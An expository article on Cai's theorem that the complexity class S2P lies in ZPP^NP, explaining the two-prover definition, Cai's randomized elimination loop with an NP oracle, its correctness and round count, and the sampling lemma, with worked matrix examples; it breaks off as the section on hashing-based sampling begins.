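# Cai's theorem: simulating S2P with a zero-error randomized algorithm and an NP oracle

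## Two competing provers, a fast verifier and the theorem

Cai's theorem is a result in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time, randomness or outside help a computer needs to solve them. It concerns yes/no questions argued by two provers with unlimited computing power, one for "yes" and the other for "no". Each submits one written argument without seeing the other's, and a verifier with limited computing time reads both and decides. S2P is the class of questions that a verifier can settle correctly in this way, as long as the prover defending the correct answer argues as well as it can. Jin-Yi Cai proved in 2001 that a randomized algorithm can settle the same questions without the provers, and never give a wrong answer, if it can consult a subroutine for a certain kind of search problem. ZPP^NP is the class of problems such algorithms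 can solve, so in symbols the theorem is S2P ⊆ ZPP^NP.

### Polynomial time, NP and the SAT oracle

A *language* is a set of strings, and deciding the language means determining, for any input x, whether x belongs to the set. Any yes/no question about finite objects can be put in this form by encoding the objects as strings. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time*, which theorists count as fast, if its number of steps stays below some fixed polynomial in the input's length |x|. P is the class of languages that such algorithms decide.

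NP is the class of languages whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a fast algorithm can check. *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility* (Hadzilacos, 2025) states this formally. For each language in NP, there is a polynomial-time predicate P such that x is a yes-instance exactly when some y, of length polynomial in |x|, satisfies P(x, y). Such a y is called a *certificate*. For example, one can ask whether a network of people contains a *clique* of size k, meaning k people who all know one another. Finding these people may take a very long search, but checking a proposed list is easy. coNP is the class of languages whose "no" answers have short proofs of this kind.

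The standard NP problem is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables of a Boolean formula can be set to 0 or 1 so that the formula is true. Stephen Cook proved that a fast algorithm can translate any NP question into a SAT question, so a subroutine for SAT would work for all of NP. Theorists often give their algorithms such a subroutine, called an *NP oracle* or *SAT oracle*, which answers any SAT question correctly in a single step. Nobody knows how to build a fast one, but theorists use the oracle to study how hard a problem would remain if NP problems could be solved in a single step.

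A superscript marks the oracle, so P^NP is the class of languages that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide with an NP oracle. Lecture notes by Beame and Giotis (2004) give the example of deciding whether the largest clique in a network has size *exactly* k. The algorithm can do this with two queries, one to check whether there is a clique of size k and one to check whether there is a clique of size k + 1.

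The oracle returns only one bit per query, but an algorithm can still use it to find a solution. Take the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b)". The algorithm first queries whether the formula is satisfiable, and the answer is yes. It then sets a = 0 and queries again. The remaining formula requires b to be both true and false, so the answer is no, and a must be 1. With a = 1, it tries b = 0 and gets a yes, so b stays at 0. Then it tries c = 0, gets a no, and sets c = 1. This takes four queries, and a formula with m variables takes m + 1. The property of SAT that makes this possible is called *self-reducibility*. The same method recovers certificates for every problem in NP, because the certificate can be read off a satisfying assignment of the translated formula.

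### Coin flips without errors

ZPP, short for zero-error probabilistic polynomial time, is a class for algorithms that flip coins. It has two equivalent definitions:

- The algorithm always outputs the correct answer, and its *expected* running time is polynomial, though an unlucky run may take much longer.
- The algorithm always stops within polynomial time and outputs "yes", "no" or "don't know". A "yes" or "no" is always correct, and on every input "don't know" comes up with probability at most 1/2.

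We can turn an algorithm with good expected time into one that may abstain by stopping it after twice its expected time and outputting "don't know" if it hasn't finished. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most 1/2. Conversely, we can turn an algorithm that may abstain into one with good expected time by rerunning it with fresh coins until it answers. This takes at most two attempts on average, and the chance that twenty attempts all fail is below one in a million.

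ZPP^NP is ZPP with an NP oracle. Its algorithms flip coins, query SAT and run in polynomial time, and they either answer correctly or report that they have no answer. BPP is more permissive because its randomized algorithms may give a wrong answer with probability up to 1/3, and nothing distinguishes a wrong answer from a right one.

### The class S2P

Lance Fortnow, in a blog post, Computational Complexity's *Complexity Class of the Week* (2002), pictures S2P as a courtroom: a judge who can only do polynomial-time work, and two lawyers who file written arguments, neither having seen the other's. Formally, a language L is in S2P if there is a polynomial-time predicate P(x, y, z), with values 0 and 1, such that for every input x:

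- if x ∈ L, there exists a y such that for all z, P(x, y, z) = 1;
- if x ∉ L, there exists a z such that for all y, P(x, y, z) = 0.

The letter P stands for both the predicate and the class. The predicate is the verifier, which accepts on 1 and rejects on 0. The string y is the yes-prover's certificate and z is the no-prover's, and both have length polynomial in |x|. Cai (2001), in *S_2^p ⊆ ZPP^NP*, pads them to the same length n. For a given x, y *beats* z if the verifier accepts the pair, and z beats y if it rejects. A certificate is *irrefutable* if it beats every certificate the other side could submit. A language is in S2P if there is a fast verifier for which the correct side has an irrefutable certificate on every input.

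The exact-clique question is a good first example. The verifier accepts if y lists a clique of size k and z does not list a clique of size k + 1. If the largest clique has size exactly k, the yes-prover submits it, and the verifier accepts whatever z is. If the largest clique is bigger, the no-prover submits a clique of size k + 1, and the verifier rejects every y. If the largest clique is smaller, no y lists a clique of size k, so the verifier rejects whatever the no-prover submits.

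Russell and Sundaram (1995) proved in *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP* that S2P contains all of P^NP. In a later proof by Goldreich and Zuckerman (1997), in *Another proof that BPP ⊆ PH (and more)*, each prover submits a full transcript of the oracle algorithm's run, including the oracle's answers and an NP certificate for every "yes". The algorithm is deterministic, so two valid transcripts can first differ only at an oracle answer, where one has a "yes" and the other a "no". The verifier picks the transcript with the "yes" if its certificate for that answer is valid, and the other transcript if not. A prover who submits the true transcript with all its certificates therefore wins whatever the other prover submits.

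### An enormous matrix of zeros and ones

Fix an input x and give every possible y a row and every possible z a column. In the cell where they meet, write P(x, y, z). Here is such a matrix for certificates of two bits:

| | z = 00 | z = 01 | z = 10 | z = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y = 00** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **y = 01** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **y = 10** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **y = 11** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

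The row for y = 10 contains only ones, so 10 is an irrefutable certificate for the yes-prover, and x is in the language. For an x outside the language, the matrix would have a column of zeros instead. The remaining entries can be anything. Real instances are far too large to write out. With 300-bit certificates, the matrix has 2^300 rows, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any single entry is quick to compute, though, so the matrix still has a short description.

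No matrix can have both an all-ones row and an all-zeros column, because the cell where they cross would have to hold both a 1 and a 0. But a matrix can have neither. Changing the entry at y = 10, z = 00 in the table from 1 to 0 leaves no all-ones row and creates no all-zeros column. Every argument on either side then has a rebuttal, as in rock-paper-scissors. A predicate that produces such a matrix for even one input x does not define a language in S2P. Russell and Sundaram call S2P a "promise class" because its conditions for acceptance and rejection are not complements of each other.

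In Ran Canetti's version of the definition, both provers argue for the correct answer, whether that is "yes" or "no", and each must have a certificate that guarantees this answer whatever the other sends. Cai sketches why this version defines the same class. Each certificate gets an extra first bit that records which answer it supports. If the two bits agree, the verifier outputs that answer. If they disagree, it runs the original predicate with the certificate for "yes" as y.

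### One quantifier or two

An NP oracle lets an algorithm learn a lot about this matrix. Given a particular z, the algorithm can ask whether any y beats it. This is an NP question, with y as its certificate, and a "no" means that z is irrefutable. Given a list of fifty y's, it can ask whether a single z beats them all and, if so, use self-reducibility to find one. It cannot directly ask whether the matrix has an all-ones row, because "there exists a y such that for all z" contains two alternating quantifiers and an NP query can handle only one.

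The *polynomial hierarchy*, or PH, classifies languages by how many times such quantifiers alternate. Its first level consists of NP and coNP. At the second level, Σ2 contains the languages of the form "there exists a y such that for all z, R(x, y, z)" with R a polynomial-time predicate, and Π2 contains those of the form "for all y there exists a z such that R(x, y, z)". Each higher level adds one more alternation, and PH is the union of all the levels. Beame and Giotis define the same levels using oracles, with Σ2 equal to NP^NP.

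The crossing argument shows that S2P lies in both Σ2 and Π2. If x ∈ L, the matrix has an all-ones row. If x ∉ L, it has an all-zeros column, so it cannot have an all-ones row, because the two would cross. So x ∈ L if and only if there exists a y such that for all z, P(x, y, z) = 1, which is a Σ2 condition. Similarly, x ∉ L if and only if there exists a z such that for all y, P(x, y, z) = 0. Negating both sides shows that x ∈ L if and only if for all z there exists a y with P(x, y, z) = 1, which is a Π2 condition. An arbitrary language in Σ2 ∩ Π2 may need two unrelated predicates for its two descriptions. As Cai remarks, S2P consists of exactly the languages for which a single predicate works in both.

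The Σ2 condition can be read as a game in which the yes-prover moves first and the no-prover replies after reading the move. In the Π2 condition, the order is reversed. For a language in S2P, the order makes no difference. The prover who is right can go first, show the argument to the opponent and still win, so the secrecy in the courtroom picture restrains only the prover who is wrong.

### Circuits and promise problems

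*Complexity Theory* (Arora and Barak, 2007) describes a *Boolean circuit* as a diagram that shows how to derive an output from input bits by AND, OR and NOT operations, or gates. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so deciding a language takes a separate circuit for every input length. For a fixed k, SIZE(n^k) is the class of languages whose circuits need only on the order of n^k gates, where n is the length of the input, as is usual for circuits, and not of a certificate. P/poly is the union of these classes over all k. A language can be in P/poly even if no algorithm can find its circuits. For example, a language made up only of strings of 1s has at most one member of each length, so the circuit for each length needs only one hard-wired bit to record whether that string is in the language. Such a language is in P/poly even if no algorithm can decide it.

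A *promise problem* is a yes/no question in which some inputs are excluded, and any answer is acceptable on those inputs. The term goes back to *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography* (Even, Selman and Yacobi, 1984). *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse* (Hirsch and Volkovich, 2026) uses the problem of deciding, given a circuit and a number m, whether at least m inputs make the circuit output 1 ("yes") or at most m/2 inputs do ("no"). Counts in between fall outside the promise. An algorithm may consult an oracle for a promise problem, but it must be correct however the oracle answers queries outside the promise.

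### What theorists knew before 2001, and what Cai proved

Canetti and, independently, Russell and Sundaram introduced S2P in the mid-1990s. Both wanted to sharpen Michael Sipser and Clemens Lautemann's theorem that BPP lies in Σ2 ∩ Π2. Russell and Sundaram also had in mind a question of Uriel Feige's about interactive proofs in which the provers cannot fully see each other's strategies. Canetti showed that BPP lies in S2P. Russell and Sundaram proved the stronger result that S2P contains MA, the randomized version of NP, in which a prover (Merlin) sends a certificate and a verifier (Arthur) checks it using coin flips, with a small chance of error. The best upper bound on S2P known at the time was Σ2 ∩ Π2, which follows from the definition.

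In 1997 Goldreich and Zuckerman proved that MA also lies in ZPP^NP, a result that Vikraman Arvind and Johannes Köbler found independently. Their algorithm draws a batch of random coin sequences for Arthur and asks the oracle for a certificate that Arthur would accept under all of them. A second step checks the certificate, so the algorithm never errs. S2P and ZPP^NP now looked alike, since both contained MA and P^NP and lay inside Σ2 ∩ Π2. In a diagram of the classes in this region, Goldreich and Zuckerman used a single symbol, X, to stand for either S2P or ZPP^NP, and added that they did not know how the two were related.

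Cai settled one direction in April 2001:

**Theorem.** S2P ⊆ ZPP^NP.

Cai proved that every language in S2P has a randomized polynomial-time algorithm with a SAT oracle that, given x, outputs either the correct answer or "don't know", the latter with probability at most 1/2. The algorithm collects yes-prover certificates one at a time, so that fewer and fewer no-prover certificates can beat them all. In a 2002 Computational Complexity post, Fortnow called the result a "big breakthrough" for S2P. It includes the earlier theorem about MA as a special case. Combined with an observation by Samik Sengupta about S2P, it also gave the strongest form then known of the Karp–Lipton theorem, which concerns what would follow if NP had small circuits.

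S2P lies between P^NP and ZPP^NP, which differ only in that ZPP^NP allows coin flips. Many theorists expect that coin flips add no power here. Fortnow notes in a follow-up post, Computational Complexity's *Complexity Class of the Week* (2026), that under standard assumptions about replacing randomness with deterministic computation, P^NP equals ZPP^NP, so S2P equals both.

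## The elimination loop and why it never gives a wrong answer

Cai's algorithm keeps a short list of yes-prover certificates and looks for no-prover certificates that beat everything on it. If x is not in the language, the no-prover has an irrefutable certificate, which no list can eliminate. So if a list eliminates every no-prover certificate, x must be in the language, even if no single certificate on the list is irrefutable.

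For a list Y of yes-prover certificates, the *surviving set* Z(Y) is the set of no-prover certificates that beat every y in Y. In the four-by-four matrix of the previous section, the row for y = 00 has zeros in columns 00 and 10, so both survive the list {00}. Appending y = 01 eliminates column 00, and then y = 11 eliminates column 10. The list {00, 01, 11} leaves no survivors, even though it does not contain 10, the matrix's only irrefutable certificate.

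Such a list is hard to build quickly. One could ask the oracle for any survivor z, ask it for a y that beats z, append that y and repeat, rejecting if no y beats z. This loop never gives a wrong answer, but it can take exponential time, because each new y may eliminate only one survivor. Suppose every row of the matrix has a single 1, on the diagonal, except the last row, which contains only ones. If the loop's searches try 0 before 1 at every bit, each round before the last adds the row whose only 1 is in column z. The loop adds the all-ones row last, bringing the list to 2^n entries.

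Cai's loop instead looks for a y that beats every survivor in a random sample. In the diagonal example, only the all-ones row beats two different survivors, so if the sample contains two different survivors, the oracle finds that row.

### The algorithm

As before, the certificates on both sides have length n. Padding makes n a power of 2, so log n is a whole number. Logarithms here and below are to base 2.

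1. Start with a list Y that contains one arbitrary certificate, such as the string of n zeros.
2. Ask the oracle whether any z beats every y in Y. If none does, **accept**.
3. List the members of Z(Y) one at a time, stopping early if the count reaches n² + 1. If Z(Y) turns out to have at most n² members, ask about each of them whether any y beats it. If there is a member that no y beats, **reject**. Otherwise **accept**.
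4. If Z(Y) has more than n² members, use coin flips and the oracle to draw a sample Z′ of polynomially many of them. Ask whether any single y beats every member of Z′. If none does, **reject**. Otherwise find such a y, call it y\*, and append it to Y.
5. If the algorithm has now carried out step 4 n times, output **"don't know"**. Otherwise return to step 2.

Step 4 is the only step that uses randomness. Its sampling occasionally produces nothing, in which case the algorithm leaves Y unchanged, counts the round as used and goes on to step 5.

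Step 3 is a convenience. When the surviving set has at most n² members, Cai's sampling procedure returns the whole set as its sample. Without step 3, the algorithm would then check whether any single y beats all the survivors. If none did, it would reject. Otherwise it would append such a y and accept on returning to step 2.

### Turning each question into a SAT query

The question in step 2 looks too hard for an NP query, because "there exists a z such that for all y in Y, z beats y" has two alternating quantifiers. But here "for all" ranges over a short list that the algorithm has already written down. To check a proposed z, it is enough to run the verifier once for each entry:

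P(x, y₁, z) = 0 and P(x, y₂, z) = 0 and … and P(x, y_k, z) = 0.

In this condition, the input x and the certificates y₁, …, y_k are constants, and only z is unknown. Cook's theorem turns the condition into a Boolean formula whose size is polynomial in |x| and k. The cap in step 5 keeps k at most n + 1, so the algorithm can always write the formula in polynomial time.

To list survivors in step 3, the algorithm first recovers one survivor, z₁, by self-reducibility. Then it searches for a survivor different from z₁, then one different from both z₁ and z₂, and so on. Each extra condition only compares two strings. Each survivor takes about n queries, so a full listing takes about n³.

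The oracle could decide in one query whether there are more than n² survivors, since a list of n² + 1 different survivors is a certificate of polynomial length. The threshold must be polynomial, because a list of 2^(n/2) survivors, for example, would be too long to serve as an NP certificate.

The other question in step 3, whether any y beats a particular survivor, is already an NP question. In step 4, the algorithm asks whether some y has P(x, y, z) = 1 for every z in Z′. Z′ is also an explicit list of polynomial length, so this question works the same way as the one in step 2.

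Sampling also requires a fast test for membership in Z(Y), which the same k runs of the verifier provide. In *Finding Irrefutable Certificates for S_2^p via Arthur and Merlin*, Chakaravarthy and Roy (2008) combine copies of the verifier's circuit, one for each row on the list, into a single small circuit that recognises the surviving columns. This circuit is a short description of the surviving set, even if the set has 2^200 members.

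### Why every answer is correct

The definition of S2P guarantees an irrefutable y if x ∈ L and an irrefutable z if x ∉ L. The proof uses the guarantee for x ∉ L to justify both cases where the algorithm accepts, and the guarantee for x ∈ L to justify both cases where it rejects.

The algorithm accepts in step 2 when the oracle answers that no z beats every certificate in Y. If x were outside L, some irrefutable certificate z₀ would beat every y in {0,1}^n, including those in Y. This would contradict the oracle's answer, so x ∈ L.

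If the algorithm accepts in step 3, it has listed all the survivors, and for each one the oracle has found some y that beats it. If x were outside L, the irrefutable z₀ would beat everything in Y and would therefore be on the list, but the oracle would have found no y that beats it. So x ∈ L. The list must be complete because a partial one might omit z₀.

In this case different survivors may lose to different y's, so the algorithm may not have found one certificate that beats them all. Fortnow points out in *Search versus Decision for S_2^P* (2025) that Cai's algorithm can eliminate every column and still leave many rows that might be the all-ones row.

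When the algorithm rejects in step 3, it has found a z that no y beats. If x were in L, some irrefutable y₀ would beat this z. So x ∉ L, and z is an irrefutable certificate for the no-prover.

The algorithm rejects in step 4 when no single y beats every member of the sample Z′. If x were in L, the irrefutable y₀ would beat every z in {0,1}^n, including those in Z′. So x ∉ L. This argument holds for any Z′, even one chosen to mislead the algorithm.

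The other three arguments also don't depend on how the certificates got into Y. The coin flips can affect how long the algorithm runs and which proof it finds, but they can't make a proof invalid. Even if an adversary chose every coin flip, the algorithm would at worst answer "don't know".

The loop's correctness depends on the promise that one side has an irrefutable certificate. Neither side has one in the altered four-by-four matrix of the previous section, where the entry at y = 10, z = 00 is 0. Since n = 2, the threshold n² is 4, so the algorithm never needs to sample. It starts from row 00 and lists the surviving columns, 00 and 10. Row 01 beats column 00 and row 11 beats column 10, so the algorithm accepts even though no row is irrefutable.

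The mirror image of the algorithm keeps a list of columns and tracks the rows that beat them all. Starting from column 00, it finds one surviving row, 01. Column 01 beats that row, so the mirror image rejects. This is the opposite of the first run's answer, although both runs followed the rules.

The accepting run has established only that no column is all zeros, and the rejecting run only that no row is all ones. Both are true of this matrix. The algorithm needs the promise to go from "the no-prover has no irrefutable certificate" to "the yes-prover has one". Chakaravarthy and Roy make the same observation about lists, noting that an arbitrary matrix may have both a set of rows that together beat every column and a set of columns that together beat every row. In the altered matrix, rows 00, 01 and 11 together beat every column, and columns 00 and 10 together beat every row.

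### How many rounds it takes

We show that the algorithm is fast by tracking the size of the surviving set. Each new certificate in Y adds a condition that survivors must meet, so the set never grows. We call a round of step 4 *successful* if it ends the run or if y\* beats at least half of the current survivors, and *unlucky* otherwise.

At the start there are at most 2^n survivors. After t successful rounds that do not end the run, at most 2^(n−t) remain. This number is at most n² once t reaches n − 2 log n, and step 3 then determines the answer. For example, with 256-bit certificates there are at most 2^256 survivors at first, and n² = 65,536 = 2^16, so 240 successful rounds are enough.

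Cai shows that a round is unlucky with probability at most 2^(−n), because there is almost never a y that beats every survivor in the sample but fewer than half of all survivors. The bound holds whatever the list Y contains, since each round uses fresh random bits.

An unlucky round wastes some time and may leave a weak certificate on the list, but it undoes no earlier progress. If the sample contains any survivors, y\* still eliminates all of them, so the set of survivors shrinks a little. The algorithm doesn't need to detect the unlucky round or remove y\*, because the correctness proofs hold for any list.

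The total failure probability follows by adding up the chances of an unlucky round. If the first n − 2 log n rounds of sampling are all successful, the algorithm gives an answer before it reaches the cap. The probability that at least one of them is unlucky is at most

(n − 2 log n) · 2^(−n) < n · 2^(−n).

For n = 256, this is below 2^(−248). The definition of ZPP^NP would have allowed "don't know" with probability 1/2.

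The true probability is much smaller, because the algorithm can finish within n rounds even if some are unlucky. It runs out of rounds only if at least 2 log n of the first n − 1 are unlucky. There are fewer than n^(2 log n) ways to choose 2 log n of these rounds, and the probability that all the chosen rounds are unlucky is at most 2^(−2n log n). The probability of "don't know" is therefore at most (n · 2^(−n))^(2 log n). With 256-bit certificates, the algorithm can have 15 unlucky rounds and still finish, and the bound is 2^(−3968).

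The loop can also run without the cap until it gives an answer. Each round succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n), so the expected number of rounds is at most (n − 2 log n)/(1 − 2^(−n)), which is less than n. This version fits the definition of ZPP in terms of expected running time.

Either way, each round takes polynomial time. The verifier runs once per listed certificate inside each formula, the listing takes about n³ queries, and the sampling and the search for y\* take polynomially many more. Together with the bound on the number of rounds, this proves the theorem, provided the sampling works as Cai says.

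### Treating the two provers differently

The loop gives the provers different roles, even though the definition of S2P is symmetric. The algorithm keeps yes-prover certificates on the list Y for the rest of the run but discards its sample of no-prover certificates after every round.

If x ∈ L, the irrefutable y₀ beats every sample, so the oracle can always supply a y\*, and the run continues until there are no survivors or few enough to list. If x ∉ L, the irrefutable z₀ survives every round. The run may end early, when no single y beats the sample, or continue until z₀ appears on the list in step 3. In the extreme case where the matrix has one column of zeros and ones everywhere else, the starting row eliminates every column except z₀, and the algorithm rejects without flipping a coin.

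The algorithm also works with the provers' roles swapped. This version keeps a list of no-prover certificates, tracks the yes-prover certificates that beat them all, and exchanges "accept" and "reject" throughout. Formally, it is Cai's algorithm applied to the complement of L, with the provers renamed and the verifier's output reversed, so the correctness proof and round count are the same.

Chakaravarthy and Roy's loop also adds a row that beats at least half of the remaining columns, but they designed it for matrices that are guaranteed to have an all-ones row. They don't know in advance which side has the irrefutable certificate, so they run both this loop and its mirror image, and one of the two may return a useless list. They then use a single NP query to determine which list beats every opposing certificate. Cai needs only one loop because a failed search for y\* proves that x ∉ L.

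Hirsch and Volkovich instead build both lists in a single loop, using an approximate counting oracle in place of coin flips. The surviving rows are those that beat every listed column, and the surviving columns are those that beat every listed row. Progress is measured by the number of surviving rows times the number of surviving columns. In each round, they estimate whether ones or zeros are more common where the surviving rows and columns meet. If the estimate favors ones, they list a row that beats more than a quarter of the surviving columns. If it favors zeros, they list a column that beats more than a quarter of the surviving rows.

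The product therefore falls below three quarters of its previous value in every round. It starts at 2^(a+b) for certificates of lengths a and b, so the loop ends within 3(a + b) + 1 rounds, or 6n + 1 when both lengths are n. This is more than six times Cai's bound of n − 2 log n, but this version also works without the promise. On any matrix, it ends with a list of rows that together beat every column or a list of columns that together beat every row.

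## Finding one certificate that beats at least half of the remaining opponents

Cai's loop finishes quickly because y\*, the certificate that each round of sampling adds to the list, almost always beats at least half of the surviving no-prover certificates. The algorithm only ensures that y\* beats everything in the sample Z′, without counting how many survivors it beats. A short probability calculation shows that this is enough.

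### Why the algorithm samples survivors

If x ∈ L, some y beats at least half of the survivors, because the irrefutable y₀ beats them all. The algorithm can't rely on finding such a y by picking one at random, because in the diagonal matrix of the previous section, only one row in 2^n beats more than one column. Instead, it uses the NP oracle to search for a good row.

Whether some y beats at least half of Z(Y) does not appear to be an NP question, because even for a known y, checking that it beats half of 2^200 survivors seems to require counting the ones it beats. Chakaravarthy and Roy, whose loop also needs such a row, describe this as a PP query. PP is the class of problems of deciding whether more than half of an exponentially large set of strings pass a fast test. Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time algorithm with a PP oracle can decide every language in the polynomial hierarchy,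 which contains S2P by definition. A proof that relied on a PP oracle would therefore establish nothing new about S2P.

Sampling replaces the huge set Z(Y) with an explicit list short enough to include in an NP query. The new condition on y is stricter in one way, since y must beat every opponent in the sample, not just half. But when x ∈ L, the irrefutable y₀ always meets it.

### Bad certificates and the union bound

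Cai calls a yes-prover certificate *bad* if it beats fewer than half of the survivors. More than half of the survivors beat a bad certificate, and only those would remain if the algorithm appended it to the list. A certificate that beats exactly half is not bad, since appending it still halves the surviving set. Whether a certificate is bad depends on the current list. For example, a certificate already on the list beats no survivors, so it is bad as long as any survivors remain.

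Suppose for now that the algorithm draws m survivors uniformly and independently, with repeats allowed. A particular bad certificate beats each draw with probability below 1/2, so it beats all m with probability below 2^(−m). For m = 20, this is less than one in a million.

That bound would be enough if the algorithm chose the certificate before drawing the sample. But the oracle searches all 2^n certificates for one that beats a sample already drawn. Even if each bad certificate is unlikely to beat the whole sample, with so many candidates some may do so by chance, and the oracle could return one of them. So the proof has to show that probably *no* bad certificate beats the whole sample.

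It does this with the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events depend on each other. There are at most 2^n bad certificates, so

Pr[some bad certificate beats all m draws] < 2^n · 2^(−m) = 2^(n−m).

With m = 2n, this is below 2^(−n). For 256-bit certificates, the algorithm would draw 512 survivors. Each bad certificate would beat them all with probability below 2^(−512). There are at most 2^256 bad certificates, so the chance that any of them beats all 512 is below 2^(−256). In general, any y\* that the oracle finds beats at least half of the survivors, except with probability below 2^(−n).

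The sample size depends on the number of candidates for y, because the sample must rule out every bad one, but it grows only with the logarithm of that number. It does not depend on the number of survivors, so the same 512 draws are enough whether there are a million survivors or 2^250.

A smaller sample would also work. With m = n + 1, the failure probability is below 1/2, so a loop without a cap would still finish in fewer than 2n rounds on average. With m = n, the bound only guarantees a failure probability below 1, but this is enough to prove that there is always some list of n survivors that no bad certificate beats. Recognising such a list seems to require the same counting as before, so the algorithm draws a longer list at random, and nearly every list of 2n draws works.

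The target of one half is also a choice. If we wanted y\* to beat at least nine tenths of the survivors, the sample would have to rule out every certificate that beats fewer than that. Such a certificate can beat each draw with probability close to 0.9, so keeping the failure probability below 2^(−n) would take about 13n draws per round. The number of rounds would fall from about n to about 0.3n, but the total number of draws would rise from about 2n² to about 4n². A target of one half gives the smallest total in this calculation. Any constant fraction keeps the number of rounds proportional to n, so Hirsch and Volkovich can use rows that beat slightly more than a quarter of the surviving columns.

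### The sampling lemma in place of uniform draws

Drawing a uniform survivor is harder than it sounds. The simplest method is to pick random n-bit strings until one turns out to be a survivor. If 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings survive, each attempt succeeds with probability 2^(−128), so this would take far too long. Cai therefore proves a lemma that promises less than uniform sampling but is enough for the union bound:

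**Sampling lemma.** Let S be a set of n-bit strings that a polynomial-time algorithm can recognise. There is a randomized polynomial-time procedure with a SAT oracle that draws a sample S′ of polynomially many members of S such that, for every subset T containing more than half of S,

Pr[S′ contains no member of T] ≤ 2^(−2n).

A sample of 2n uniform draws from S would satisfy the lemma. But the lemma only requires that the sample rarely miss any given majority of S, so its members may depend on one another, and some members of S may turn up more often than others. Cai's procedure produces such a sample with random hash functions.

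To apply the lemma, take S to be the surviving set Z(Y). For a bad certificate y′, let T be the set of survivors that beat y′. T contains more than half of the survivors, because y′ is bad. If y′ beats the whole sample, then the sample contains no member of T, which happens with probability at most 2^(−2n). Adding this up over at most 2^n bad certificates gives

2^n · 2^(−2n) = 2^(−n),

the same bound as in the calculation with uniform draws.

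The lemma fixes T before the procedure flips any coins. The proof needs only one such subset for each bad certificate, so the union bound covers at most 2^n subsets. A small sample can't hit every majority at once. If it contains fewer than half of the survivors, the survivors outside it form a majority that it misses. A set of N survivors also has about 2^(N−1) majority subsets, which is far too many for the union bound.

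Fortnow notes on the blog *Computational Complexity* that Cai's proof builds on an earlier learning algorithm by Nader Bshouty and colleagues. Tamon (2014) explains in *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle* that this algorithm also uses random samples, taking a majority vote of polynomially many random candidate functions instead of all of them.

### What the oracle's answer proves

If the oracle answers that no y beats every member of Z′, then x is not in the language, however unrepresentative the sample, because an irrefutable y₀ would have beaten every member. Chakaravarthy and Roy call a set like Z′ *collectively irrefutable*, meaning that every y loses to at least one member, although each member may lose to some y.

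If x ∉ L and every y is bad, the union bound shows that almost certainly no y beats the sample, so the algorithm rejects. If instead some y beats at least half of the survivors, the oracle may find a y that beats the sample, and the surviving set then almost certainly shrinks by half or more.

If the oracle does find a y\*, this certificate need not beat every survivor. A certificate that beats all but one in a thousand survivors beats 512 uniform draws with probability about 0.6. If there are many such certificates, some will probably beat every draw, as the irrefutable one does, and the oracle may return any of them. All of them are good enough for halving the surviving set.

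The survivors that beat y\* remain for the next round, and the algorithm draws its next sample only from them. The next y\* must therefore beat a sample of columns that every certificate on the list so far has lost to. The algorithm can't reuse the old sample, because y\* beats every column in it, so none of them survives.

### A 16-by-16 example

Let the certificates on each side be the four-bit numbers 0 to 15, so n = 4. Row 2 beats every column, so it is irrefutable and x is in the language. Row 0 beats columns 0 to 11, and row 15 beats columns 12 to 15. Each remaining row y beats the four columns that have the same remainder as y when divided by 4.

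The list starts as {15}. Row 15 eliminates columns 12 to 15, so the twelve columns from 0 to 11 survive:

| Rows | Columns they beat | Survivors beaten, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 15 | 12 |
| 0 | 0 to 11 | 12 |
| 4, 8, 12 | 0, 4, 8, 12 | 3 |
| 1, 5, 9, 13 | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 3 |
| 6, 10, 14 | 2, 6, 10, 14 | 3 |
| 3, 7, 11 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 3 |
| 15 | 12 to 15 | 0 |

Rows 0 and 2 are good, and the other fourteen are bad. Row 15 can't beat any sample of survivors, which leaves thirteen bad rows that might beat one.

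With only twelve survivors and a threshold n² of 16, the real algorithm would list them instead of sampling. The example ignores this shortcut.

Suppose the algorithm draws 2n = 8 survivors uniformly and gets columns 7, 2, 10, 5, 0, 7, 3 and 11. Row 7 beats columns 3, 7 and 11 but loses to column 2. The other bad rows also each lose to at least one column in the sample, so only rows 0 and 2 beat every sampled column. The algorithm uses self-reducibility to find one of these two rows. It finds row 0 (0000) if it tries 0 before 1 at each bit, and row 2 (0010) if it tries 1 first.

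Suppose the algorithm gets row 0, so the list is now {15, 0}. Row 15 beats columns 12 to 15 and row 0 beats the rest, so no column beats both rows, and the algorithm accepts. Column 0 beats row 15 and column 12 beats row 0, so the no-prover could have refuted either certificate alone. The algorithm has still used the two together to decide correctly that x is in the language, without finding row 2.

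Each of the thirteen bad rows beats a random survivor with probability 3/12 = 1/4, so it beats all eight draws with probability 1/65,536. By the union bound, the chance that at least one bad row beats all eight is at most 13/65,536, or about 1 in 5,000. With four draws, the bound is 13/256, or about 5%. The general formula 2^(n−m) gives much looser bounds, 1/16 for eight draws and 1 for four, because it also covers the case of sixteen bad rows that each beat nearly half of the survivors.

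Even 13/65,536 is an overestimate, because the union bound counts rows 1, 5, 9 and 13 separately although they beat the same survivors and so get through on the same samples. Some bad row gets through only if all the draws leave the same remainder when divided by 4. This has probability 4 · (1/4)^8 = 1/16,384 for eight draws and 1/64 for four.

Suppose the algorithm draws only four survivors and gets columns 1, 9, 5 and 9. Rows 0, 1, 2, 5, 9 and 13 all beat the whole sample. A search that tries the bit 1 first returns row 13, which eliminates columns 1, 5 and 9 and leaves nine survivors instead of at most six. Rows 0 and 2 still beat all nine, and the algorithm can find one of them in the next round.

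If column 5 is changed to beat every row, including rows 0 and 2, and all other entries stay the same, x becomes an input outside the language. The list {15} still has columns 0 to 11 as survivors, and rows 0 and 2 now each beat eleven of them. Eight uniform draws include column 5 about half the time, in which case no row beats the sample and the algorithm rejects. Otherwise, the oracle almost certainly returns row 0 or row 2, and either one eliminates every survivor except column 5. The next sample then contains only column 5, so the algorithm rejects.

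## Sampling opponents with hashing and an NP oracle

Each round of the loop needs random survivors, but guessing strings until one survives can take far too long. Searching with the oracle always finds a survivor, but the order of the search determines which one. If the search tries 0 before 1 at every bit, it returns the same survivor every time.

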